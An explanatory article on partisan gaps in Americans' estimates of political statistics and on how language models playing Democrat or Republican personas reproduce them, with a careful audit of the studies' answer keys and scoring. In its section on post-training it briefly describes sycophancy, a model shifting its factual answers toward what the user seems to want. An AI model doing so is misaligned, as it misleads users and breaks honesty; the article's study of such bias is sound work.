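# Partisan slant and accuracy in language models' estimates of US political statistics

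## What is a partisan gap in factual estimates, and do people believe the numbers they give?

Americans often argue about unemployment, taxes, immigration and military spending. Government agencies publish statistics on all of these subjects, but Democrats and Republicans tend to give different figures when survey researchers ask. The partisan gap is the difference between the average answers of Democrats and Republicans to one factual question. Many people now ask such questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers have begun to test whether the models have acquired the same slants and how accurate their figures are.

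People's estimates of the US unemployment rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency show a partisan gap. The official rate for December 2016, his last full month in office, was 4.7% (Roush and Sood, 2026, *An Unclear Gap*). Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked members of both parties for the rate in an experiment published in 2019. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), which reanalysed the answers, reports that both parties guessed too high and that Republicans guessed higher. The size of the gap between the parties doesn't show how accurate either one is. For example, if Democrats averaged 6% and Republicans 8%, the gap would be two percentage points, but both groups would have overestimated the rate, Democrats by less.

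Which party gives the gloomier answer depends on who is president. Unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican Ronald Reagan. When the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, asked about the change in 1988, over 80% of strong Republicans said that unemployment had got better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2013, *You Cannot be Serious*). By 2000, after eight years of the Democrat Bill Clinton, Republicans were giving the gloomier answers, according to earlier work by the political scientist Larry Bartels (cited in Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013, *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*).

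Bartels and many others took answers like these as sincere. In their view, party loyalty filters what people notice and remember, so the two sides end up believing different things. Alternatively, people may know, or half know, that their answers are wrong and give them to support their party. Which explanation is right matters for language models too, because a model learns from what people write, whether or not the writers believe it.

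### How a language model could acquire the gap

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a huge body of writing, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any passage, including one that begins "In December 2016 the US unemployment rate was". Producing a figure this way, from the parameters and without looking anything up, is called recall. The model has no table of checked statistics to draw on. Its training text contains the official 4.7%, but also rates for other months, forecasts, misprints and figures people asserted in arguments.

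Developers turn this text predictor into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They train it on examples of good replies, then have it write its own. Human raters, or automatic graders that stand in for them, score these replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The result is the chatbot that the public uses. Its default answer is the one it gives when the prompt assigns it no role and includes no information about the user.

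A prompt can also give the model a persona, an identity to adopt. This can be a short request to answer as "a typical Republican" or a brief biography. One persona that Chuang and colleagues used was Isabella Johnson, a 67-year-old strong Democrat from Portland, Oregon, a widowed retired teacher who has two grown children and likes birdwatching. A persona changes which continuations are probable but leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

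A language model could pick up the human partisan gap by copying its training text. Prior and colleagues open their paper with an example of a partisan claim. Shortly after the government reported 7.8% unemployment for September 2012, Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, tweeted that Obama's people had doctored the number. If enough people repeat a claim like that, it becomes part of the text that follows the words "unemployment under Obama" in the training data. Copying would then pull the model's default answer towards whichever party's version is more common in that data.

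A model might instead learn what partisans typically say without its own answers becoming slanted. Predicting text well requires inferring who is writing, since a campaign leaflet and a statistical bulletin continue differently after the same opening words. A model with that skill could give 4.7% by default and 8% when playing a Republican. So a gap that appears only when the model plays a persona is not evidence that its default answer is slanted.

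Post-training can also introduce slant, because it rewards the answers raters prefer and raters have political views. If they mark down true figures that embarrass their party, or give the benefit of the doubt to false ones that help it, training will move the model's default answer towards the figures they like. Raters may also prefer replies that agree with the user, which encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user seems to want. Comparing a model before and after post-training would help to identify slant from rewards, since slant from copying should be present beforehand. The two can occur together, and one can seldom tell from a single biased answer which of them produced it.

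### What happens when partisans see each other's guesses

Chuang and colleagues took the title of their replication with language models from Becker, Porter and Centola's *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*. The original paper starts from the old finding that the average of many people's guesses is often better than most of the individual guesses, and can improve further when people see what others have said. Theories of polarisation predict that this should fail within a single party, where everyone leans the same way and talking would only reinforce the lean.

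To test the prediction, the researchers ran two web experiments in which every group consisted entirely of Democrats or entirely of Republicans. In each experiment, participants answered four factual questions that tend to divide the parties, on subjects such as the change in unemployment under Obama and the change in the number of undocumented immigrants. They then saw the average answer of peers in their group and could revise their own. They did this twice, giving three estimates per question.

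Accounts of the study differ on how many people took part. Sloat's news report from the week of publication, *Polarizing Echo Chambers Had an Unexpected Effect on Political Misinformation*, gives 2,240 across the two experiments, while Chuang and colleagues give 1,120. Since the second figure is exactly half the first, it very probably counts only one experiment. Confusingly, Chuang and colleagues cite this smaller figure even though they pool all eight questions into a single analysis.

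Chuang and colleagues express each group's average as a percentage above or below the correct figure, so that questions in dollars, people and percentages can be compared. On that scale the gap between the parties was large, about 33 points on average, and in the direction their loyalties would suggest. For a quantity whose true value is 4.7%, this gap would be about 1.6 percentage points, though the gap varies a good deal between questions. The 33-point average covers all three rounds of answers. The parties drew closer over the rounds, so their first answers, given before anyone had seen a peer's guess, were presumably further apart.

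Seeing the party average made estimates more accurate. In the same reanalysis, the error of the group averages fell between the first and third rounds by an amount equal to about 33% of the correct figure, with a standard error of nearly 7. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), a notice from Porter's institution, reports a 35% gain for individual beliefs, a separate measure whose similarity to the first is a coincidence. Democrats' and Republicans' estimates also moved closer together, although neither group saw the other's answers.

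In earlier research on crowds, Becker and his co-workers had offered the explanation that people whose first guess is good tend to revise it less. When everyone sees the same kind of feedback, people who are badly wrong change their answers a lot and people who are nearly right barely change theirs, so the average moves towards the truth. If both parties begin above the true unemployment rate and both move down towards it, the gap between them shrinks without any contact. Many answers started far from the truth. The analysis excluded about 8% of the human responses as too extreme, which for the unemployment rate meant answers of 47% or higher.

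This is evidence against the idea that partisan numbers are firm convictions. Someone certain that unemployment stood at 8% would have little reason to revise that number after hearing what a few fellow Republicans guessed, and even less reason to revise it in Obama's favor. The answers look more like loose estimates with a partisan lean. They do not look like pure pretense either, since, as Becker stressed in the university's notice, a substantial gap appeared even though participants had a motive to be accurate.

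### Paying people to be right

Partisan cheerleading is giving a survey answer that flatters one's party without believing it. In a 2015 article, Bullock and colleagues modeled how this might work and tested the model using financial incentives.

Their model takes a Democrat who must choose between an answer that makes Democrats look good and one that makes Republicans look good. Let *p* be the probability, in her own mind, that the Democratic answer is true. Let *c* be the pleasure she gets from cheering for her party, and *I* the payment for a correct answer. Honesty has some value to her as well, which the model sets equal to the probability that her answer is true. The Democratic answer is then worth (1 + *I*)*p* + *c*, the Republican answer is worth (1 + *I*)(1 − *p*), and she gives the Democratic one whenever

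*c* ≥ (1 + *I*)(1 − 2*p*).

If she thinks the Democratic answer has a 30% chance of being right, she will still give it without payment as long as cheering is worth at least 0.4 to her. A payment of 1 raises that threshold to 0.8, so a Democrat who values cheering at between 0.4 and 0.8 switches to the answer she thinks is true. If she has no idea which answer is right, *p* is 0.5 and the right-hand side is zero at any payment. She keeps cheering because the other answer is no more likely to earn the money.

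A partisan gap can therefore remain when people are paid for correct answers, even if the parties don't disagree about anything. To remove the guesses, the researcher has to pay for "don't know" as well. In the paper's worked example, "don't know" is worth 1.25 to the Democrat who has no idea of the answer, 0.75 in money and 0.5 for being honest. Either substantive answer has an expected value of 1 to her, plus whatever she enjoys about cheering for her party, so she chooses "don't know" unless that enjoyment is worth more than 0.25.

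Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment within a national internet survey in October 2008 and analyzed answers from 419 Democrats and Republicans. Participants had 20 seconds to answer each of twelve questions. For a random half, each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, which the researchers valued at about 17 cents a question. They scored answers from 0 for the most Republican to 1 for the most Democratic. On the eight political questions with a clear partisan gap, the incentive reduced the difference between the parties by 55%, from 0.118 to 0.053. To detect people looking up answers, two of the twelve questions asked for obscure facts, the price of gold in 1980 and the date of Bangladesh's independence. Participants offered the incentive did no better on these than the others, so cheating does not explain the result.

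The second experiment, in 2012, included 795 partisans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who answered by moving a slider along a scale. The gap was widest on unemployment under George W. Bush and under Obama. One group could earn between 10 cents and a dollar for each correct answer. Another could also earn a fifth to a third of that amount for choosing "don't know". Compared with participants offered no incentive, the gap was about 60% smaller in the first group and about 80% smaller in the second.

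Prior, Sood and Khanna independently reached a similar result in an article also published in 2015. They asked five questions about the economy, including the unemployment rate and the federal debt, in nationally representative surveys of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Some respondents could earn $1 per correct answer in 2004 or $2 in 2008. In 2008, another third were offered no money but read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy would help the research. Prior and colleagues found that the money and the message each cut the partisan difference by about half. The message worked about as well as the $2, which suggests that many people had been treating factual questions as requests for their opinion.

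These experiments are now old, and American politics has become more bitter since, but a smaller, later survey is consistent with their results. *Is that a fact?* (Browne, 2024) describes this survey of 300 Americans, which the doctoral student Seth Emblem ran in late 2021. It used updated versions of the earlier questions and added new ones on subjects where misinformation is common, such as the efficacy of vaccines. The gaps were widest on the misinformation questions, and payment reduced those gaps the most.

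A smaller gap under payment does not prove that people already knew the right figure. Prior and colleagues acknowledge that money may also make respondents reconsider a reflexive answer. A Republican who has no idea what unemployment did under Obama may guess that it rose, because he thinks Democrats are bad for the economy, and may think again if he is paid for a correct answer. His first answer was a partisan guess rather than a lie. If he answers "don't know" instead, he no longer adds to the gap, but that doesn't show that the parties agree on the facts.

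On some subjects, the partisan gap remains even when people are paid for accurate estimates. Farjam and Bravo (2024), in *Do you really believe that?*, asked 902 Americans on Mechanical Turk, 71% of them Democrats, about either global warming or race and crime. Participants first said how far they agreed with a statement, such as that US temperatures had risen drastically over a century. They then estimated a related official figure, earning up to $2 depending on how close they came. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the statement on each topic. Their paid estimates of the temperature change in a randomly chosen state did not differ, but they gave different paid estimates of how much higher homicide mortality was in a state with a large Black population than in one with a small one.

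That evidence is limited on both topics. The unpaid task asked for agreement and the paid task asked for a number, so payment may only partly explain why partisans gave similar answers on warming. The remaining gap on race and crime is modest, and the regression analysis found no statistically significant difference between the two topics in how party affected paid estimates.

The political scientists Carolyn Roush and Gaurav Sood, who generally favour the cheerleading account, list Berinsky (2017) and Peterson and Iyengar (2020) as further evidence against it. In the payment experiments, a fifth to a half of the gap also remained. Bullock and colleagues regard their 2008 estimate as a lower bound on cheerleading, since larger prizes might have reduced it further, but some of the remaining gap is probably sincere. The most defensible reading is that about half of the partisan gap in an ordinary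 survey disappears when people have a reason to be careful, and that much of the rest comes from people who do not know the answer and guess in their party's favour.

The partisan writing that a language model learns from should therefore mix belief with cheering and guesswork, because nobody pays people who write speeches, posts and comment threads for accuracy. It is seldom clear from the words which is which. A model that imitates a Republican's answer has learned something about how Republicans talk, but it has seen far less text from which to learn what they would say with money at stake.

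### How wide the gap usually is

The studies described above used questions on which the researchers expected the parties to differ. Roush and Sood (2022), in *A Gap in Our Understanding?*, asked how typical such differences are. They collected 162,083 responses to 187 questions from 47 surveys between 1986 and 2016, including the unpaid groups from the two payment studies. They measured the share of each party that answered correctly. This measure can miss a difference between the parties' average estimates, because two parties can have equal shares of correct answers while their mistakes lean in opposite directions.

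The average difference was 6.5 percentage points and the median 4.6. The difference exceeded 10 points on fewer than a third of the questions. On 28% of them, a party's supporters were less likely than their opponents to know a fact that suited them, the opposite of what was expected. Of the differences in the expected direction, 45% were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Opposite signs partly cancel in the average, but ignoring the sign raises it only to 9.2 points. Questions with no obvious partisan angle, such as the office held by one of Bush's cabinet members, don't explain the low average, which was still 6.4 points without them. Ignorance was a bigger problem than party, since only about 42% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans answered the typical question correctly.

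Partisan differences ranged from 16 points in the unexpected direction to 49 in the expected one, partly because the questions took different forms. Differences were about 6.6 points larger when the answer options were vague, such as "got better" or "stayed about the same". Roush and Sood explain why with the example of two well-informed officials who both know that unemployment rose from 4.0% to 4.2% under a Republican president. The Democrat says that it got worse and the Republican that it stayed about the same, but neither is wrong about the facts. The American National Election Study relies heavily on vague options, and it supplied the data for much of the early research, including Bartels's finding of differences of 12 to 36 points for 1988.

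In 2026 the same two researchers showed that partisan context changes people's judgments even when they are given the figures. They told participants in two online surveys, from 2020 and 2023, that unemployment had gone from 5.0% to 4.8% and inflation from 2.1% to 1.9%. Half read that this happened in Obama's last year in office, and half that it happened while Republicans controlled Congress. Among the 1,425 partisans in the earlier survey, 61.9% said that unemployment got better when the question mentioned their own side, compared with 46.0% when it mentioned the other. Roush and Sood found the same tendency for inflation in both surveys, but the 2023 result for unemployment was too imprecise to tell whether the tendency was there too. Earlier questions in each survey had already put people in a partisan frame of mind, which may have enlarged the effect.

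None of these respondents had to remember or guess a statistic, so differences in what they knew about the two rates cannot easily explain why they disagreed. Some may have disbelieved the figures, some may have set a different bar for what counts as better, and some may have answered to support their party. A question that asks for the rate itself, as Becker's did, gives respondents less latitude, but it also requires the researcher to decide which published rate is correct.

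## How is a slanted estimate measured, and against what correct answer?

Researchers score a guess against an answer key, the figure that the study treats as correct. Becker, Porter and Centola's two experiments used eight questions in total, and Chuang and colleagues list all eight with their keys in an appendix to the replication.

| What participants had to estimate | Answer key | Party that usually guesses higher |
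|---|---|---|
| Individual donations to John Kerry in the 2004 election, given that George W. Bush received $269.8 million | $224.6 million | Neither |
| Share of Californians in 2010 who were Black, Hispanic or Asian | 60.2% | Neither |
| US unemployment rate in December 2016 | 4.9% | Republicans |
| Tax revenue as a share of the economy in 2010, given that it was 18.5% in 1980 | 14.6% | Republicans |
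| Share of federal spending in fiscal year 2016 that went to the Department of Defense | 15% | Democrats |
| Percentage change from 2007 to 2016 in the number of unauthorised immigrants from Mexico, given that it was 6.9 million in 2007 | −27.8% | Republicans |
| Percentage change in the unemployment rate over Obama's time in office | −46% | Republicans |
| US soldiers killed in Iraq between 2003 and 2011 | 4,486 | Neither |

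On the two questions with negative keys, a higher guess means a smaller fall, or a rise.

The answer keys for the unemployment rate, the change in unemployment and the change in Mexican immigration do not match the published statistics. The keys for taxes and defence match only under one of several reasonable definitions.

### Checking the keys

The official unemployment rate for December 2016 was 4.7%, not 4.9%, according to *The Employment Situation* (2017), the monthly report in which the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the rate. The 4.9% may be an average. The monthly figures in the same report average 4.9% for 2016, and Brundage and Cunningham's *Unemployment holds steady for much of 2016* (2017) gives 4.9% for the second and third quarters and 4.7% for the fourth.

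The mistake may not be Becker's. His team treated any answer to this question above ten times the key as extreme, and the replication adopted that rule. Chuang and colleagues give the limit as 47% in their main text, which implies a key of 4.7%, but as 49% in their appendix, which implies 4.9%. Either way, the effect is small, since someone who gives the official figure appears to be 4% too low.

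The key of −46% for the change in unemployment is further off. To fall by 46% and end at 4.7%, the rate must have started at about 8.7%, but it was about a point lower in January 2009, when Obama took office. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2009) first put that month's rate at 7.6%. The Bureau had revised it to 7.7% by the time of *Unemployment in May 2010* (2010), and by April 2024 it was 7.8% in FRED's *Unemployment Rate (UNRATE)*, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's online copy of the series. A fall from any of these to 4.7% is between 38% and 40%. If the period ends in January 2017 instead, when the Bureau reported a rate of 4.8%, the fall is 37% or 38%.

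The calculation could arguably start later than January 2009. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks households about the week that includes the 12th of the month, so the January figure describes the economy just before Obama's inauguration. February's unemployment rate was 8.1% in *Economic Indicators April, 2009* (2009), a statistical digest for Congress, and is 8.3% in the 2024 data. Starting from February, the rate fell by 42% or 43%, depending on which figure is used. A fall of 46% requires starting in March or April, for which BLS gave rates of 8.6% and 8.9% in its 2010 figures.

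On immigration, the key implies that the number of unauthorised Mexican immigrants fell by about 28%, from 6.9 million in 2007 to about 5.0 million in 2016. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Unauthorized Immigrant Total Dips to Lowest Level in a Decade* puts the 2016 number at 5.4 million, a fall of 1.5 million, or 22%. Pew's estimate for 2017 is 4.9 million, a fall of 29%, so the key's number matches neither year. Most likely, someone divided the 1.5 million drop by the 2016 number, which gives 27.8%, instead of the 2007 number, which gives 21.7%.

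Both of these keys exaggerate falls that suit the Democratic account of the Obama years. A correct answer of −22% on immigration therefore appears to understate the fall by more than a fifth, and a correct answer of −40% on unemployment appears to understate it by 13%. A researcher who used these keys to test a model for partisan slant would find a Republican lean in correct answers.

### Figures that depend on a definition

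The official unemployment rate counts people as unemployed, with few exceptions, only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. In December 2016 this left out 1.7 million people who wanted a job and had looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. It also left out 5.6 million who were working part time because they could not get full-time hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes six rates, U-1 to U-6. The official rate, U-3, was 4.7% that month, while U-6, which adds both of those groups, was 9.2%. A Republican who answers 9% may be exaggerating or may be thinking of a broader measure such as U-6. Either way, the answer is scored as an error of more than 80%.

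Becker's question also asks "what percentage of people were unemployed", which makes the correct answer less clear. The official rate divides the 7.5 million unemployed by the 159.6 million people in the labour force, meaning those who have a job or are looking for one, rather than by all people. As a share of the 254.7 million civilians aged 16 and over whom the survey covers, the unemployed were 3.0%. If "unemployed" means without a job, and so includes students and retired people, the answer is 40%. That is below the limit for extreme answers, so it would stay in the data as an overestimate of more than 700%.

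The defence question has a similar problem with its denominator. The federal government spent about $3.9 trillion in fiscal year 2016, and nearly $600 billion of it went to defence, so 15% is right. But Congress sets only about $1.2 trillion of that total in its annual spending bills. About half of this discretionary spending, which excludes programmes such as Social Security and Medicare that run under permanent law, went to defence. Campaigners who want a smaller military often use the discretionary share, and someone who remembers it and answers 50 is 233% too high by the answer key. The question specifies every dollar the government spent, so 50 is wrong, but the error may come from remembering a true figure for a different total, and Democrats are more likely to make it.

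The answer key for the tax question, 14.6%, is federal revenue as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). The question does not specify federal taxes, and including state and local taxes would raise the figure by several percentage points. The reference figure given in the question, 18.5% for 1980, is also federal, but only someone who already knows the federal numbers would recognise that.

### Figures that change after publication

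Statistical agencies revise their figures, and each published version is called a data vintage. Most revisions to the unemployment rate come from seasonal adjustment. Hiring varies with holidays and school terms, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the usual seasonal pattern and removes it to make months comparable. The unadjusted rate for December 2016 was 4.5%. At the end of each year, BLS re-estimates the pattern and updates about five years of rates. In the revision published in January 2017, it lowered the rate for September 2016 from 5.0% to 4.9% and the rate for October from 4.9% to 4.8%, and left the other nine months it reviewed unchanged.

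A tenth of a point hardly affects a comparison between parties that differ by a point or two. Other statistics are revised by more. The estimate of jobs added in November 2016 rose from 178,000 to 204,000 between one monthly report and the next. A ratio can also change when only its denominator is revised. In 2013 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles GDP, began to count research and development as investment. That raised its estimates of GDP for past years, so taxes became a smaller share of GDP in those years even though the amount collected had not changed. If a model's training text spans many years, it will include several versions of the same statistic, each of which was correct when it was written.

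Immigration figures are also uncertain because nobody counts unauthorised immigrants directly. Researchers typically start from a survey estimate of everyone born abroad, subtract the number they believe to be in the country lawfully, and add an allowance for people the survey missed, making assumptions at each step. Pew Research Center cautions that for some countries and regions the margin of error is too wide to tell whether the number changed at all. Even if the estimates for Mexico were perfect, they are rounded to the nearest hundred thousand, so a fall from 6.9 to 5.4 million could be anywhere between 20% and 23%. An answer key of −27.8% would therefore be too precise even if the division were right.

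The correct answer also depends on which group the question covers. George Washington University's notice about the experiment paraphrases the question as being about all undocumented immigrants over the previous ten years, but the question in the appendix is about Mexicans between 2007 and 2016. Pew estimates that the number of undocumented Mexican immigrants fell by 29% from 2007 to 2017, while the total for all nationalities fell by 14%, from 12.2 million to 10.5 million.

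### When people dispute the source

All of these checks assume that the official figure, once properly identified, is correct. Some people reject that assumption. In 2012 Jack Welch, a private citizen, accused Obama's team of doctoring the unemployment rate. President Donald Trump made a similar charge on 1 August 2025, after BLS lowered its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours he dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said, without giving evidence, that the figures had been rigged to make him look bad. BLS routinely revises its estimates because some employers report late, but that revision was unusually large.

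Later that year a government shutdown stopped the household survey from which BLS calculates the unemployment rate. The agency could not collect the survey responses afterwards, so it published no rate for October 2025, the first gap in a monthly series that goes back to 1948. A test that includes a question about that month's rate needs to accept "there is no figure" as correct.

Distrust of the agency makes wrong answers harder to interpret. A person who believes that BLS manipulates its figures may know that it reported 4.7% and still answer 8%. The scoring treats this person as ignorant of the figure. Researchers can avoid this by asking what rate BLS reported, which trusting and distrustful people can both answer correctly. They then learn what people know about the published record, but not what they believe about the economy. For a language model, asking what BLS reported is usually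 the better test, because researchers can check the answer against a specific document.

### Turning guesses into a score

Once there is a key, Chuang and colleagues calculate a normalised error. This is the estimate minus the answer key, divided by the answer key and expressed in percent. If *x* is the estimate and *k* the key,

normalised error = 100 × (*x* − *k*) / *k*.

An estimate that is twice the answer key's figure has an error of +100%, and one that is half the figure has an error of −50%. The replication applies the formula to the average answer of a group of 35 people, not to each person's answer.

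To calculate the partisan gap on a question, the researchers subtract the Democrats' average normalised error from the Republicans'. They then multiply the result by +1 or −1, so that a positive gap always means that the parties, or the models playing them, differ in the same direction as Becker's human participants did. A negative gap means that they differ in the opposite direction.

Suppose that Republicans put the unemployment rate for December 2016 at 8% on average and Democrats put it at 6%. These guesses are invented for illustration. With the key of 4.9%, the Republicans' error is 100 × 3.1 / 4.9, or 63%, and the Democrats' is 100 × 1.1 / 4.9, or 22%. The gap is 41 points. There is a shorter way to the same number, because the key drops out of the top of the fraction when one error is subtracted from the other. If *R* and *D* are the two parties' average guesses, then before any change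 of sign

gap = 100 × (*R* − *D*) / *k*.

A mistaken key therefore distorts the partisan gap much less than it distorts measures of accuracy, because who is nearer the truth depends directly on the key. A mistaken key can widen or narrow the gap, but it can reverse the gap only if it has the wrong sign. With the official 4.7% as the key, the gap in this example would be 43 points instead of 41. Correcting the immigration key from −27.8% to −21.7% would widen every gap on that question by more than a quarter, so the printed key makes the parties look closer together than they were.

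### How the arithmetic can mislead

When the key is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign of the error. The table shows this with more invented guesses.

| Question and key | Democrats' guess | Republicans' guess | Democrats' error | Republicans' error | Gap after any change of sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, 4.9% | 6% | 8% | +22% | +63% | 41 |
| Change in unemployment, −46% | −30% | −10% | −35% | −78% | 43 |
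| Change in unemployment, −46%, with the parties using different units | −40 | −3 | −13% | −93% | 80 |

In the second row, as in the first, Republicans gave the higher number (−10% against Democrats' −30%), but their normalised error is lower. The researchers multiply by −1 on this question so that a negative error means an underestimate of how far unemployment fell, which both groups made. Without this step, Republicans would appear to have taken a more favourable view of Obama's record than Democrats did.

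The third row shows the effect of answering in different units. Unemployment fell from 7.8% to 4.7%, a drop of 3.1 percentage points, or 40%. Someone who knows both rates exactly but answers "−3" gets an error of about 93%, almost as large as if they had said that nothing changed. If Democratic personas answered in percent and Republican personas in points, their answers would differ by 80 points even though they described the same fall. Omitting the minus sign causes an even larger error, so a person who types "40" to mean a fall of 40% is 187% off.

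Human participants probably left out the minus sign at times, though nobody can tell how often. Chuang and colleagues report that only 46.9% of the human answers to this question were negative. The remaining answers imply that unemployment stayed level or rose under Obama, when it fell by more than a third. Some of those people surely believed this, some may have answered that way to express opposition to him, and others may have meant to report a fall.

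Overestimates can also weigh more than underestimates. A guess at a quantity that cannot go below zero, such as military spending, can be at most 100% too low, but it can be too high by any amount. On questions about change, there is no limit in either direction, and the filter for extreme answers removes only changes beyond 1,000% up or down. If 34 people in a group of 35 say that unemployment fell by 20% and the last one types 500, the group's average moves from −20% to about −5%, and its normalised error from −57% to −89%. That single careless answer shifts the group's score by 32 points, about as much as the average gap between the parties in the human data. Averaging over a dozen groups reduces this effect but does not remove it. The filter for California's population is set at ten times the answer key's figure, so it accepts answers of up to 602% of the people in the state.

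Some questions therefore count for much more than others in the overall result. The human gap averaged 33 points overall, but 18 on the first four questions and 44 on the last four. These figures are consistent only if the average leaves out the three questions on which Becker's team found no partisan difference, and so covers only five. Defence, immigration and the change in unemployment then account for nearly four fifths of the total. After participants saw their peers' guesses, their error also fell unevenly, by 54% of the correct figure on the last four questions and by 12% on the first four.

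One way to limit these distortions is to use logarithms, as Becker's team did for the first four questions. Logarithms treat an answer of twice the key and an answer of half the key as equally far off. Chuang and colleagues could not use them because models sometimes gave negative numbers, which have no logarithms. They instead used an alternative from the original paper's supplement, where Becker's team had found that the choice made little difference to the human results. Medians would be another option, since one extreme answer barely moves a median. Asking for the starting and ending rates separately, then calculating the change, also removes the confusion between percent and percentage points.

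### What a sound test needs

The choice of questions can favour one party even when the answer key is correct. On four of the five questions with a partisan gap, the true answer suits Democrats better: unemployment was low at the end of Obama's presidency, it had fallen a long way, fewer unauthorised Mexicans lived in the country, and federal taxes took a smaller share of the economy than in 1980. Only the answer to the defence question suits Republicans better. A model could therefore do well on these five questions by always choosing the figure Democrats would like. Two of the questions also concern the same unemployment rate, so they are not independent evidence.

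A better list would have as many facts unwelcome to Democrats as to Republicans. Immigration statistics include both kinds. According to Pew Research Center, the number of unauthorised Mexican immigrants fell between 2007 and 2016, while the number from Central America rose by 375,000. Farjam and Bravo's study, which paired global warming with race and crime, shows why a single topic is not enough. About 15% of Republicans vehemently rejected the statement that temperatures had risen, and about 30% of Democrats as strongly rejected any link between an area's racial make-up and its crime rate. Testing either topic alone would have made only one party appear to deny statistics.

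The questions also have to be balanced in the direction of their answers. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, an experiment with 350 workers on Mechanical Turk, provides a model for true-or-false questions. It used 20 little-known research findings, each suited to either a liberal or a conservative outlook, and reversed half of them to make them false. With equal numbers of true and false statements, a person who tends to agree with everything gains no advantage. The equivalent risk with numerical estimates is a habit of guessing high, which looks Republican on the unemployment rate and Democratic on defence spending. A list therefore needs questions of both kinds for the effect to cancel out.

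Control questions, on which neither party has anything to gain, help separate slant from ignorance. The donations, California and Iraq questions can serve as controls, since Becker's participants showed no partisan difference on them. If a model playing a Republican is less accurate than a model playing a Democrat on unemployment but equally accurate on the controls, partisan slant is a plausible explanation. If it is also less accurate on the controls, the persona may be making the model less accurate in general, perhaps because the prompt describes someone with less schooling. The comparison works only when the controls are about as hard as the political questions.

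Language models need repeated sampling because they choose each token partly at random. The same model may answer 4.7% to a prompt one time and 5% the next. Chuang and colleagues ran every group twelve times, which gives a good idea of how much of a difference is due to chance. But more runs do not make up for a short list of questions. The human gap of 33 points has a standard error of less than one point, yet the gap was more than twice as large on one half of the list as on the other. With a different set of eight questions, the average could easily have been 15 or 50 points. Partisan differences varied just as widely across the much longer list of questions that Roush and Sood collected.

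The wording of the question also needs to vary, because a gap that appears under only one wording may be a reaction to that wording. Researchers can ask for the unemployment rate or the change in it, with or without mentioning Obama, and with or without naming the Bureau of Labor Statistics as the source. Roush and Sood's survey respondents judged identical unemployment figures differently depending on which party the question mentioned, and a model that has learned from human writing might do the same.

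The answer key should state the definition, publisher, publication date and range of acceptable answers, so that anyone who disputes a score can see which choice they disagree with. For the change in unemployment under Obama, the key might use the official seasonally adjusted rate from January 2009 to December 2016 and accept any fall between 38% and 40%. A wider range would also allow for starting in February.

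## Do models playing Democrats and Republicans reproduce the human gap?

Chuang and colleagues gave Becker's eight questions to gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI used in ChatGPT at the time, and Vicuna-33B, an open-source model, and told them to answer as Democrats or Republicans. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the experiment doesn't measure how current models behave. It is still the most direct comparison between the estimates of real partisans and those of models playing them.

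When ChatGPT played people with detailed biographies, its answers as Democrats and Republicans differed in the same direction as in the human data, but by less than a sixth as much. When the prompt asked only for a typical Democrat or Republican, the gap was reversed. The question about defence spending accounts for nearly all of the first result and probably much of the second.

### How the experiment worked

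An agent in this experiment is one continuing conversation with a model that starts with a persona and keeps the agent's earlier answers. Chuang and colleagues put 35 agents of the same party in each group and asked every agent each question three times. Before the second and third answers, the agent saw the average of the previous answers from four other agents in its group. The researchers ran the procedure 12 times for each party, which produced about 20,000 answers for each version of the experiment.

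The prompt described the task as a game with other players and promised more money for a more accurate final answer. It also told agents to answer even if they were unsure, which ruled out "don't know." The promise of money changes the character the model has to play, even though the model itself has no use for money. A Republican trying to win a prize might give a different figure from one arguing online, and payment narrowed the gap among human partisans.

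The researchers compared simple and detailed personas. The simple persona was a single phrase, such as "A typical Republican in the USA", so all 35 agents in a group had practically the same prompt, and their first answers differed mainly by chance. The detailed personas were biographies like that of Isabella Johnson, the retired teacher from Portland. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, wrote 35 biographies for each party.

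Each model played each kind of persona under two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning before the estimate (chain of thought) and the other asking only for the estimate. With two models and two kinds of persona, this made eight versions.

### The size and direction of the gap

The table gives the results, with standard errors in brackets. Both measures are percentages of the answer key. A positive gap is in the same direction as the human gap. A negative change in error means the groups became more accurate between the first and third rounds.

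| Who answered | Persona | Chain of thought | Partisan gap | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 33.35 (0.83) | −33.16 (6.74) |
| ChatGPT | Detailed | No | 5.23 (0.28) | −7.59 (1.87) |
| ChatGPT | Detailed | Yes | 3.37 (0.25) | −1.08 (0.76) |
| ChatGPT | Simple | No | −24.91 (0.98) | −3.11 (1.47) |
| ChatGPT | Simple | Yes | −22.20 (0.67) | −2.07 (0.87) |
| Vicuna | Detailed | No | 4.36 (0.80) | −0.68 (2.51) |
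| Vicuna | Detailed | Yes | 5.68 (0.49) | 2.87 (1.27) |
| Vicuna | Simple | No | −0.14 (0.91) | 0.49 (2.47) |
| Vicuna | Simple | Yes | 3.94 (0.41) | 0.59 (1.18) |

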